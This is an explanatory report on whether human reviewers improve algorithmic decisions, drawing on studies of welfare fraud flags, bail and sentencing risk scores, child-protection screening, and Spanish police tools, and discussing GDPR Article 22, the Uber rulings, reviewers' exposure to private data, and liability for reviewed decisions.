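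After a flag, staff refused payment to non-UK nationals about as often as to UK nationals. The model may have found real fraud equally well in both groups, but staff bias could produce the same result. A flag is counted as correct in the assessment whenever staff refuse the payment, so if staff were too suspicious of non-UK nationals, the model would look more accurate than it was. Hiding the score from staff protects against anchoring but does not address prejudices they already have.

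The department concluded that concerns of discrimination were minimal, and it planned to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality. Age was the only legally protected characteristic it could measure, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its questions about the others. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an earlier internal analysis that found significant disparities related to age, disability, marital status and nationality.

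The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, examined the model and took no further action. Its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that the IMA was satisfied, based on confidential data, that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. That doesn't explain the 2.27, since the model may use another characteristic that non-UK nationals tend to share.

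Outsiders can't work out how often staff disagree with the model. The department's top civil servant wrote to parliament that staff had refused about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, which directly saved less than £5 million (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). Calculating an override rate would also require the number of flagged requests that staff approved. DWP withholds the scale of the model's use from its official register entry, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, under a freedom of information exemption.

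A mistaken flag at least does little harm in this system. When staff approved a flagged request, the median delay was one day. A full review of a claim can do much more harm. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol whose claim the department reviewed repeatedly over two years. The first review lasted almost a year, and she attempted to take her own life. The department began another review less than three months after the first ended, although it is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews.

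Nothing in her story indicates that a model selected her. But it shows how much harm selection can cause, even when a person handles the case and whatever that person decides about the money. In November 2026 the department told her it would not review her claim again. On the same day, an outside examiner upheld her second complaint.

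## Do judges, police and child-protection workers improve on risk scores?

When Michigan reviewed its old fraud findings, staff could return to the wage records and see which accusations were wrong. Nobody can do the same for a judge's decision to keep a defendant in jail before trial, because nobody can observe whether the defendant would have fled, committed a crime or appeared for trial if released.

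### Outcomes that nobody sees

Many courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a crime before trial. If a judge releases a defendant despite a score-based recommendation to detain, the court finds out whether the defendant does either. But if the judge detains a defendant despite a recommendation to release, the court can't find out what the defendant would have done if released.

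Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome of a case. It also distorts comparisons between judges. A judge who detains half of all defendants will usually see fewer new arrests among the people she releases than a colleague who detains a tenth, even if both are equally good at recognising who is dangerous. Researchers can't fix this by assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score, because the judge may have detained someone for a reason the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness.

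One way round the problem is to choose at random the cases in which the judge sees the score. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases without the score, sets bail in 250 and releases the other 750, and 160 of those commit a new crime. In another 1,000 cases the judge sees the score, sets bail in 300 and releases 700, and 140 of those commit a new crime. Because of the random choice, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would offend if released. With the score, the judge released 20 fewer of them, so 20 more must be among the people who got bail. But the judge set bail for 50 more people, so the other 30 would have stayed out of trouble. The score prevented 20 errors and caused 30. As a formula:

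change in errors = change in bail decisions + 2 × change in released people who offend

Here that is 50 + 2 × (−20) = 10 more errors. Nobody can say which 30 people got bail unnecessarily, but the total is enough to judge the tool. The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This assumption could fail if the judge told defendants about the score.

Another way to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved is to use courts that assign cases to judges at random. If a lenient judge releases nearly everyone with a low score, researchers can see how those defendants behave. The low-scoring defendants whom a strict judge detains would presumably have behaved the same way if released.

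### One judge in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) used the first method in Dane County, Wisconsin. The county's score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a defendant's age and criminal history to predict missed hearings, new crimes and new violent crimes. A fixed formula then recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. The data cover 1,891 first-arrest cases. The judge saw the score and recommendation in about half of them, chosen at random.

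The judge paid some attention to the recommendations. The judge's decisions differed from them in 30.1% of cases when the judge did not see them, and in 24.5% when the judge did. But seeing the recommendations did not make the decisions measurably more accurate.

The trial had no group in which the score decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues had to estimate how well it would have done. Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 version of the paper gives the decisions the judge made without seeing the score:

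| | Score recommended release | Score recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released without a deposit | 510 | 195 |
| Judge set cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The judge and the score disagreed about 284 people. The judge released 195 of them, so the court knows whether they offended and therefore whether the judge or the score was right. Whether the other 89 would have offended is unknown. Assuming that all of them would have, and then that none would, gives the lowest and highest possible figures for the score's accuracy. Data from the cases in which the judge saw the score narrow the range further.

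Even within that range, following the score alone would have meant cash bail for substantially more people who would have committed no new crime. The difference was clearest for non-white defendants. Whether the judge was better overall depends on how the errors are weighed. Ben-Michael and colleagues could say with confidence that the judge was better only if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing somebody who then commits a crime. They found no ratio between 0.01 and 100 at which the score was clearly better. Recommendations from the language model Llama 3, given the same facts about each defendant, were also harsher than the judge's decisions.

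The score's threshold may be part of the problem. The score recommended cash bail for 36% of the defendants in the table, while the judge set it for 25%. Even a score that ranks people well will produce many unnecessary bail decisions if the county sets the threshold too low. The results are also interim, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. The trial also covers only one judge, as Grimon and Mills (2026) point out.

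### Sixty-two judges in another city

A much larger study reflects less well on judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

The study separates skill from leniency by holding each judge's release rate constant. For a judge who released 83 of every 100 defendants, Angelova and colleagues asked what would have happened if the court had released the 83 with the lowest risk scores. They used the near-random assignment of cases to estimate how the defendants that judge detained would have behaved if released. On this test, a judge who merely prefers to release more people than the tool's designers did would match the algorithm, and a judge can beat it only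 by choosing people who behave better once released.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that nearly 70% would have done better by choosing whom to override at random.

The successful minority of judges resembled the others in politics, demographics and years of experience, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants. Far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement, which was the one notable difference in background. They differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the less successful judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The successful judges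 were also more likely to order treatment or counselling as a condition of release.

The less successful judges overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been caught in a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk people in unrelated cases, but the behaviour of those they released did not detectably improve.

Angelova and colleagues can estimate how many good judges the city has, but they say their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify individual judges reliably, even with an average of about 610 cases per judge. This makes it hard for a court to let the best 10% override freely and restrict everyone else. Teaching all the judges which outside information is useful might be more practical, though the study didn't test this.

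The Wisconsin judge may have been one of the better judges. The studies also tested the score differently. The Wisconsin study applied the score's own harsh threshold, while the larger study used the score only to rank defendants and set the threshold by each judge's release rate.

### When judges want something else

By law, the bail judges in the larger study could consider only the risk of missed hearings and new crimes, which is also what the score predicted. When sentencing, however, judges may consider how blameworthy the offender is as well as how dangerous.

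Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia, where judges received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower scores. But the study found no detectable improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration, even though judges had been explicitly told that the tool was meant to reduce the prison population, according to the abstract of a talk by Stevenson at Harvard's data science initiative (HDSI, 2021). Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 version adds that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

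Age explains part of this. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they get high scores, but judges considered them less culpable and so tended to treat them leniently. This leniency looks like a series of bad overrides if success means less reoffending. But if a 19-year-old deserves a shorter sentence than a 40-year-old who did the same thing, the judges were right to depart from a score that could not take this into account. Data on reoffending can't settle whether younger offenders deserve shorter sentences.

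Kentucky's bail reforms show how a recommendation can change decisions without giving the judge new information. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, the state had used risk scores since 1976 and only later added recommendations. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* could therefore separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 30–40% more common, for example increasing them from 50 in 100 defendants to between 65 and 70.

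Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the judges' liability for mistakes, much as caseworkers can share the blame when they approve a wrong score. Giving judges an excuse can therefore change their decisions. This may be useful if fear of blame was making them too harsh, but a wrong recommendation would change their decisions just as effectively.

According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky rose by only 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed the tool.

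Judges may also have followed the recommendations unevenly. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, summarise an earlier paper in which Albright found that the gap between Black and White defendants widened after the reform, for two reasons. Judges in whiter counties followed the lenient recommendations more often, and individual judges overrode them more often for Black defendants than for White ones. Requiring each judge to treat Black and White defendants alike would have removed only the second cause. The Kentucky analysis that Green and Chen mention found no effect on racial disparities, so it is uncertain how much the reform contributed to the gap.

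### A computer fault in Pittsburgh

The most encouraging evidence about reviewers comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, which estimates the risk that the authorities will later remove a child from the home or receive another report. Above a certain risk of removal, the system labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

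For a while, some of the tool's scores were wrong because a fault in the database queries returned zeros in place of real data, such as counts from a family's past records. This let De-Arteaga and colleagues study how screeners respond to wrong scores in real cases, which would be unethical to set up deliberately. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones shown to screeners, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

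Screeners were good at catching scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of families for investigation if the true score was higher, and around 30% if it wasn't. Among cases that should have carried the mandatory label, they sent about the same share for investigation whatever the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The investigators who visited these families tended to agree with the screeners. In the same score range, they opened a case for over half of the families whose scores were too low and for 15% of the others.

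Screeners did less well when the score was too high. They left uninvestigated 34% of all the families that the system labelled mandatory, and 43% of those it had labelled by mistake. They were therefore modestly more likely to override wrong labels than labels overall.

Screeners were still following the tool to some extent. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but afterwards a larger share of those investigations involved families with high scores. The share of investigations that led to a new case rose from 18% to 21%.

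This is a better result than in the breast-screening study, where readers missed many cancers that the AI hadn't flagged. One likely reason is that the screeners had the missing facts at hand. They heard what the caller said, which was not part of the score, and they could look up the family's records, which still had the correct information that the tool had turned into zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that these screeners had learned the job before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score might not look at the records as carefully.

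The study counts a score as wrong only when the software miscalculated it. This is an important limit, because a correctly calculated score can also be a bad guide to what a child needs, and the study doesn't show whether screeners catch those errors. The screeners may not even have thought of themselves as correcting the software, since someone who reads the file and reaches her own conclusion will agree more with a score based on the full file than with one based on zeros.

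Screeners also seem to have reduced a racial gap that the algorithm alone would have produced. Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analysed four years of Allegheny decisions and interviewed the staff. If the county had followed only the algorithm, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for White children, compared with 9 points under the screeners' decisions. The staff said they considered the whole situation and allowed for what they saw as the algorithm's weaknesses. A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer, since it could also come from ignoring some Black children who needed help. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who compared decisions before and after the tool's introduction, found only slight changes in the rates for Black and White children. The two results are consistent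 if the screeners kept the tool from adding much to the existing gap.

### A trial with hospital records

In *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, Grimon and Mills used a randomised trial to test whether a tool like this protects children. The trial covered 4,681 children reported to the authorities in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which families to investigate. For a random half of households, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of entering foster care. The score summarised the family's history with the authorities and did not include the new allegation. The teams did not have to use it, but their notes mention a score in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

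Grimon and Mills avoided the selective labels problem by using statewide hospital records. A child who breaks an arm appears in those records whether or not a social worker visited.

The group without the score had about 17 hospital admissions with an injury per 100 children. The group with the score had about 3 fewer, a 21% reduction that narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068). Grimon and Mills also combined six hospital measures, including injuries, avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs, into one index of harm, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower with the score (p = 0.046). They chose the six measures before the trial but not this way of combining them, so the p-value warrants some caution. The most dramatic figure, a 60% fall in the number of children with extreme levels of harm, comes from an analysis they did not plan in advance.

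Surprisingly, a family's chance of being investigated was almost unrelated to its score, whether or not the teams had the tool. They investigated about 30% of families in both groups. The measures that agencies normally use, such as how often staff follow the tool, would suggest that the social workers ignored it.

However, the teams chose different families to investigate when they had the score. The children they decided not to investigate suffered less harm later, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. When they did investigate, they were more likely to find an injury, with the rate rising from 6% to 11%. Almost all the benefits were in complicated cases, such as those with words like "unclear" in the notes.

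A possible explanation comes from the meeting notes, where teams with the score wrote more about who had custody, whether there were other children, and what was new compared with the family's past. Grimon and Mills think the tool saved teams the work of piecing together an old file, so they could spend more time on the current allegation. But they can't rule out that seeing any number on the screen would have reminded the teams to think about family history.

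The trial tested whether an algorithm improves social workers' decisions. For oversight, the relevant question is whether social workers improve on the algorithm's decisions, which the trial could not test because the law did not allow the score to decide. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They made assumptions that favoured the algorithm, and under realistic ones the teams with the score still did better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The algorithm alone would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the social workers did by themselves.

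The estimates suggest that the score narrowed racial and other gaps in harm, but they are not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result because of an error in how the statistical software handled the test, which Grimon and Mills have since corrected. They also found that the score reduced investigations of low-risk Black children, but the whole sample included only 170 Black children.

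### Police and prison staff in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner will attack her again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the software proposes a level from negligible to extreme, and the level determines how much protection the woman gets. Officers can raise the level but can't lower it. In a 2022 external audit, the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the proposed level in 95% of cases.

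Allowing overrides in only one direction makes sense if a missed danger is far worse than unnecessary protection, but it means officers can correct only ratings that are too low. The New York Times reported in 2024 that in a judicial review of 98 killings, the system had rated 55 of the women as negligible or low risk. The 55 cases don't give an error rate, because most women in the system have low ratings and the vast majority of them survive. Counting the women with high ratings who were never attacked wouldn't show how often those ratings are wrong either, because police protection may have prevented attacks. In 2020 Spain's National Court held the state liable for the death of a woman whose risk the Civil Guard had rated as negligible.

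Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to rate inmates' risk of violence and reoffending, and the ratings feed into decisions on leave and parole. Staff can change the ratings, but according to official figures from 2021, they disagreed with the tool 3.2% of the time. Like the Polish clerks' early override rate of under 1%, this figure alone is little evidence of whether staff improve on the tool's ratings.

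### Why the results differ

The child-protection workers had a large advantage over the score because it left out the allegation they were discussing. Grimon and Mills suspect that this was one reason the tool worked, since the teams could easily see what they could contribute. Including every available fact in a score may make it more accurate but leave its reviewers with less to add.

Extra information isn't enough, though. The 62 bail judges also had details that their algorithm lacked, including a description of the charges and notes from court staff, and most of them used these badly. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The Colorado teams had to reach a unanimous decision, so a worker who overreacted to a terrible recent case had to persuade about four colleagues. The unanimity rule may have helped, but the trial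 did not compare teams with individuals, and the reductions in harm did not differ clearly between larger and smaller teams.

Bail judges also get lopsided feedback. They hear about it when a defendant they released commits a violent crime, but they never find out that a defendant they detained would have behaved well. A judge who learns from this feedback will become stricter, whether or not that is warranted. Child-protection workers have a similar gap in their feedback, but they do see many families again. The average child in the Colorado trial was the subject of 2.2 reports in 17 months. A court could give its judges better feedback by showing them how people with similar files behaved after other judges released them.

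Finally, a reviewer may have a different goal from the score. This difference seems to have been useful in Colorado, where the score predicted which children would end up in foster care, but the teams had to decide which families a visit would help. A family that had just been investigated might gain little from another investigation. In Virginia, a similar difference made the judges' overrides look like failures, because the study measured reoffending and the judges also cared about blame. Before an agency counts an override as an error, it has to decide whether the reviewer was supposed to predict the same thing as the score.

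## Does human review protect privacy?

Human review in Colorado meant that about five social workers read about the injuries and custody arrangements of families who may have done nothing wrong.

The claim that human review protects privacy can mean two things. It can mean that review protects people from being judged by their data alone, which Article 22 of the GDPR addresses. It can also mean that review protects the data itself, for example when a reviewer stops a letter that reveals somebody's diagnosis. The difficulty with the second claim is that a reviewer has to see the data to check it.

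### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 applies if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

1. Is there a decision about a person?
2. Is it based solely on automated processing? This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's health, reliability or performance at work.
3. Does it have legal effects for the person, or affect them about as seriously? Automatically refusing an online loan application is a standard example.

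The EU's Court of Justice held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects is unlawful in principle, even if the person affected never complains. An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the result and have a human intervene. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

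If a person takes part before a decision is made, the law may therefore not count the decision as automated, whereas a person who steps in afterwards, at the applicant's request, is a safeguard for an automated decision.

This creates a bad incentive. Suppose a lender's software rejects 1,000 applicants a month, and the lender hires a clerk to confirm each rejection. If the clerk's confirmation counts as human involvement, the lender no longer needs an exception to Article 22, and the applicants lose their rights under that article to human intervention and to contest the result. If the clerk also catches no errors, the applicants are worse off than they would be without the clerk.

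European regulators tried to prevent this with guidelines that treat a decision as solely automated unless the human involvement is meaningful and not just a token gesture (cited in LOTI's *Humans in the lead*, a 2026 report for London's local authorities). The EDPS suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume that the system is operating by itself. Its example is police in Durham, England, who had the final say over what happened to suspects but frequently followed a tool that rated the suspects' risk of reoffending. The EDPS offers this suggestion as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

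### When the score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA case, after a German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it considered a trade secret. It also argued that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions.

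If the Court had accepted this, the woman could not have got a proper explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one, because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself a decision, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the ruling was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22.

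An agency that sells scores therefore can't avoid Article 22 just because someone at the bank makes the final decision. But the Court did not set a threshold for how strongly the bank has to rely on the score. Article 22 very probably covers a score that determines the outcome of 98 in 100 applications, but it is harder to say whether it covers one that determines 60 in 100.

A loan officer who examines every application independently might agree with an accurate score 98% of the time, so a high agreement rate doesn't prove that the officer relies on the score.

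### Two courts and Uber's fraud team

Dutch courts have had to decide what a reviewer must do for the review to count as meaningful human intervention. Several Uber drivers sued after the company deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software flagged suspicious activity, but a specialised team then investigated and could deactivate an account only if two employees agreed. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* recounts that the court accepted this process as meaningful human intervention in 2021.

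In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers whose deactivations it considered. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had not shown how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that these three drivers had been given a chance to respond. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the Kraków team had talked to a suspended driver before deciding whether to make the suspension permanent. The court found that Uber had not shown the team's work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", as quoted by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court.

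The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed them before deactivating the account, which made real human involvement plausible.

The two courts differed mainly in how much proof they wanted. The first accepted Uber's description of its procedure, while the second looked for evidence that the procedure had made a difference to these drivers. A company that wants to rely on its reviewers should therefore keep records of what they did in each case.

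The interview also affects whether a driver is judged by data alone. An employee who reads only the trip records that the software used is still judging the driver by data. On a phone call, the driver could explain that a suspicious detour was due to a closed road.

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824.99 million over automated decisions about drivers. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers to CNIL, the French privacy regulator, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority found that Uber had, without any human intervention, suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. Uber denies that it automated permanent deactivations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions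 and deactivations*. Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company would appeal.

The fine gives companies a strong reason to add human review, but it doesn't show how good that review has to be, because the authority found that there had been no review at all.

People can hardly review some decisions before they take effect. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software chooses the driver and sets the pay for each ride. Nobody could sensibly approve each offer while a passenger waits. If these decisions significantly affect drivers, as the foundation claims, Uber would need one of the article's exceptions, and the foundation argues that none applies.

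### Britain's new rules, and a proposal to change the EU's

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026).

Under the amended law, reproduced in *Rights of the data subject*, organisations in Britain may now automate most significant decisions if they inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The law still restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data. Ministers can also specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful human involvement.

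The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out what reviewers must do in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Reviewers need the authority to change the result, enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and a chance to act before the decision takes effect. They should also consider the data behind the decision. They must carry out this review for every person, so spot checks are not enough.

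The ICO accepts an HR manager's review of clocking-in data as sufficient human involvement in a decision to warn an employee about lateness, and its example doesn't mention the manager talking to the employee. The Amsterdam appeal court might have wanted more evidence that the review affected the decision.

The guidance was still a draft in August 2026. It will feed into a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, as Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains.

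Many organisations seem to overestimate how much humans are involved in their decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers it engaged with thought their recruitment software only supported decisions, but the evidence suggested that the software was often making them. In one case study, the software labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every candidate, but studies the green ones and barely glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO would count those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button and other candidates got a proper review.

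Surveys of human oversight call for caution, because the manager who glanced at the red candidates could truthfully have said that they checked the outputs. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight.

British employers can now choose between reviewing every candidate and automating the decision with safeguards. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 50 qualified people. A reviewer who catches 40% of these mistakes would correct 20 of them without any candidate having to complain. If the employer automates the rejections and 10 of the 50 complain, a careful person who corrects 80% of those cases would fix only 8. At least 25 would have to complain for the safeguards to do as well as the reviewer. But a manager who barely looks at rejected candidates might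 not correct any mistakes. If the employer describes this as meaningful involvement, the candidates may never hear that they could have contested the decision.

The EU may loosen its rule too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The exceptions would stay much the same, but a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal would need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. It is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed parts of the AI Act.

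### The reviewer sees the data

Some of the clearest evidence that review can expose private data comes from voice assistants. Companies paid people to listen to recordings and check how well the software had understood them. These reviewers had to hear what users had said, although they were not in the loop because the assistant had already responded.

In July 2019 the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS listened to more than 1,000 recordings that contractors had been checking for Google. In 153 of them, nobody had deliberately activated the device. Some recordings contained addresses, which helped the journalists find the speakers. The Guardian reported the same month that Apple's contractors regularly heard medical details and couples having sex. Apple replied that people reviewed less than 1% of daily Siri activations and that the recordings were not linked to users' Apple IDs. Removing that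 link would not protect somebody who mentions their own name and address.

In January 2025, Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over Siri recordings, and a year later Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle one over its assistant. Both companies denied wrongdoing. The lawsuits were largely about accidental recordings and what the companies did with them, so the settlements don't establish that human review is unlawful in itself.

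Chatbots create a similar problem, since people may type things they would not tell a stranger. In August 2025 Business Insider reported that contractors who evaluated conversations with Meta's AI had seen users' names, phone numbers and photos. Meta said it had strict policies on access to personal data.

Privacy can suffer when too many people have access to recordings. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Ring, a maker of home cameras owned by Amazon, had given all its employees and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine access to customers' videos, whether or not they needed it. The FTC said one employee had watched thousands of recordings of women in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million.

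### Showing reviewers less

The GDPR's principle of data minimisation requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose. This is in tension with meaningful human involvement, which requires the reviewer to consider the data behind the decision. Several measures can reduce the conflict, but each has a drawback.

Redaction works well for details that don't affect the decision. A caseworker can usually judge a fraud score without knowing the claimant's name or phone number. But if the agency also hides medical records, the caseworker may not find out that the claimant missed an appointment because she was in hospital. Heavy redaction could therefore lower the catch rate, and might also fail the ICO's test.

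Reviewing only a sample of decisions exposes fewer people's files. If an agency makes 10,000 decisions and reviews a random 2%, its reviewers see 200 files instead of 10,000. This can be enough to estimate how often the system is wrong, but no human is involved in the other 9,800 decisions. If any of those are significant, the agency would have to provide the safeguards in Britain and would need an exception in the EU.

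With tiered access, a caseworker first sees only the records behind the main reasons for a score, and opens the rest of the file if something seems wrong. If one in ten of 10,000 cases requires the full file, caseworkers open 1,000 full files. However, they may never open the part of a file containing the fact that would have made them suspicious.

An access log records who opened which file and when. The log doesn't prevent snooping, but it can reveal snooping if somebody checks it, which may deter staff who know this. It can also help show whether human involvement is meaningful. If a caseworker approved 60 decisions and the log shows that they never opened a file, the agency will struggle to argue that they reviewed those decisions.

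Companies can also ask permission and let fewer people listen. After the reports in 2019, Apple stopped keeping Siri recordings by default, asked users to opt in, and said that only its own employees would listen to them.

### Do people catch privacy errors?

A reviewer might still protect data overall if they reliably stopped the system from revealing it to others. The best measurements of this skill come from an older task, removing identifying details from medical notes. Neamatullah and colleagues (2008), in *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, reported how many of these details people found in nursing notes:

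| People checking each note | Average share of details found | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One | 81% | 63–94% |
| Two | 94% | 89–98% |
| Three | 98% | 98–99% |

Two people who each miss 19% of identifying details, independently of each other, would be expected to find about 96% between them (1 − 0.19²). Actual pairs found slightly fewer, which suggests that some details are hard for everyone to spot. Neamatullah and colleagues' software found about 94% in a new set of notes, roughly as many as two people.

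One missed detail can be enough to identify a patient. If a document contains ten such details and a reviewer has an 81% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all ten is about 12%. That rises to 54% if the chance of finding each detail is 94%, and to 82% if it is 98%.

These people were looking only for identifying details. A caseworker who is mainly checking whether a decision is right would probably find fewer. Software that marks likely names and dates could help a reviewer find more, unless the reviewer stops looking for details the software missed.

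There is little direct evidence on how often reviewers catch personal data in AI-written text, such as a letter or an agent's message. Such disclosures may be harder to spot than a name in a nursing note. Suppose an AI agent drafts an email telling an employer that a worker will be away on Tuesday for chemotherapy. The email is accurate and contains no identity number or address for a reviewer to remove. The reviewer would see the problem only if they knew that the worker hadn't told her employer she was ill.

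## Who is liable when a reviewed decision causes harm?

If a reviewer approves the email about the worker's chemotherapy and her employer then dismisses her, she may want compensation. She can't sue the AI agent that wrote the email, because only the reviewer is a legal person, and courts have long experience of deciding whether a person was careless. This is much of the appeal of a human signature, since it lets an organisation name somebody when a court or a journalist asks who made the decision.

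Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as the default safeguard in American rules on public-sector AI, including those of Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana. He warns that a person can remain formally responsible while relying heavily on the machine.

### One missed bleed, three possible defendants

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to check brain scans. The tool marks a scan as normal and a radiologist agrees after a quick look, but the patient has a bleed and suffers brain damage. The patient could sue the radiologist, the hospital (the deployer) or the company that built the tool (the provider), and would have to prove something different in each case.

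The claim against the radiologist would be for malpractice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that in American and German courts, the patient generally has to show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the injury. The radiologist clearly owed the patient a duty. But careful radiologists also miss some bleeds, so the patient has to show that a reasonably careful one would have acted differently, and that this would have prevented the damage.

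The hospital usually has to pay for its employees' negligence, even if its managers did nothing wrong. It can also be negligent itself, for example by giving the radiologist far too many scans or ignoring reports that the tool had got worse. This matters if the radiologist did as well as anyone could have in the time available. The hospital may also have contributed to the radiologist's mistake if, to save time, it chose a tool that gives direct answers. In Spatola's research, people relied more over time on AI that did this, and this reliance made them worse at spotting even obvious errors.

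The patient could bring a claim against the provider, arguing that the tool was defective or that the provider had exaggerated what it could do. One wrong output doesn't prove a defect, since even a tool that finds 99% of bleeds misses one in 100. The patient may have to show that the tool missed more bleeds than the provider claimed, and the provider probably holds the data needed to prove this.

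Each defendant has an incentive to blame the others. The provider can say its tool only gives advice. The hospital can say it bought an approved product and hired a qualified radiologist, and the radiologist can blame the tool and the workload. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who studies malpractice, told AJMC (2026) that he expects AI developers to be better able to protect themselves from liability.

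### The moral crumple zone

Blame can fall on the person closest to an accident even if they had little control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology. Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, but she thinks public blame can influence how courts and investigators assign responsibility.

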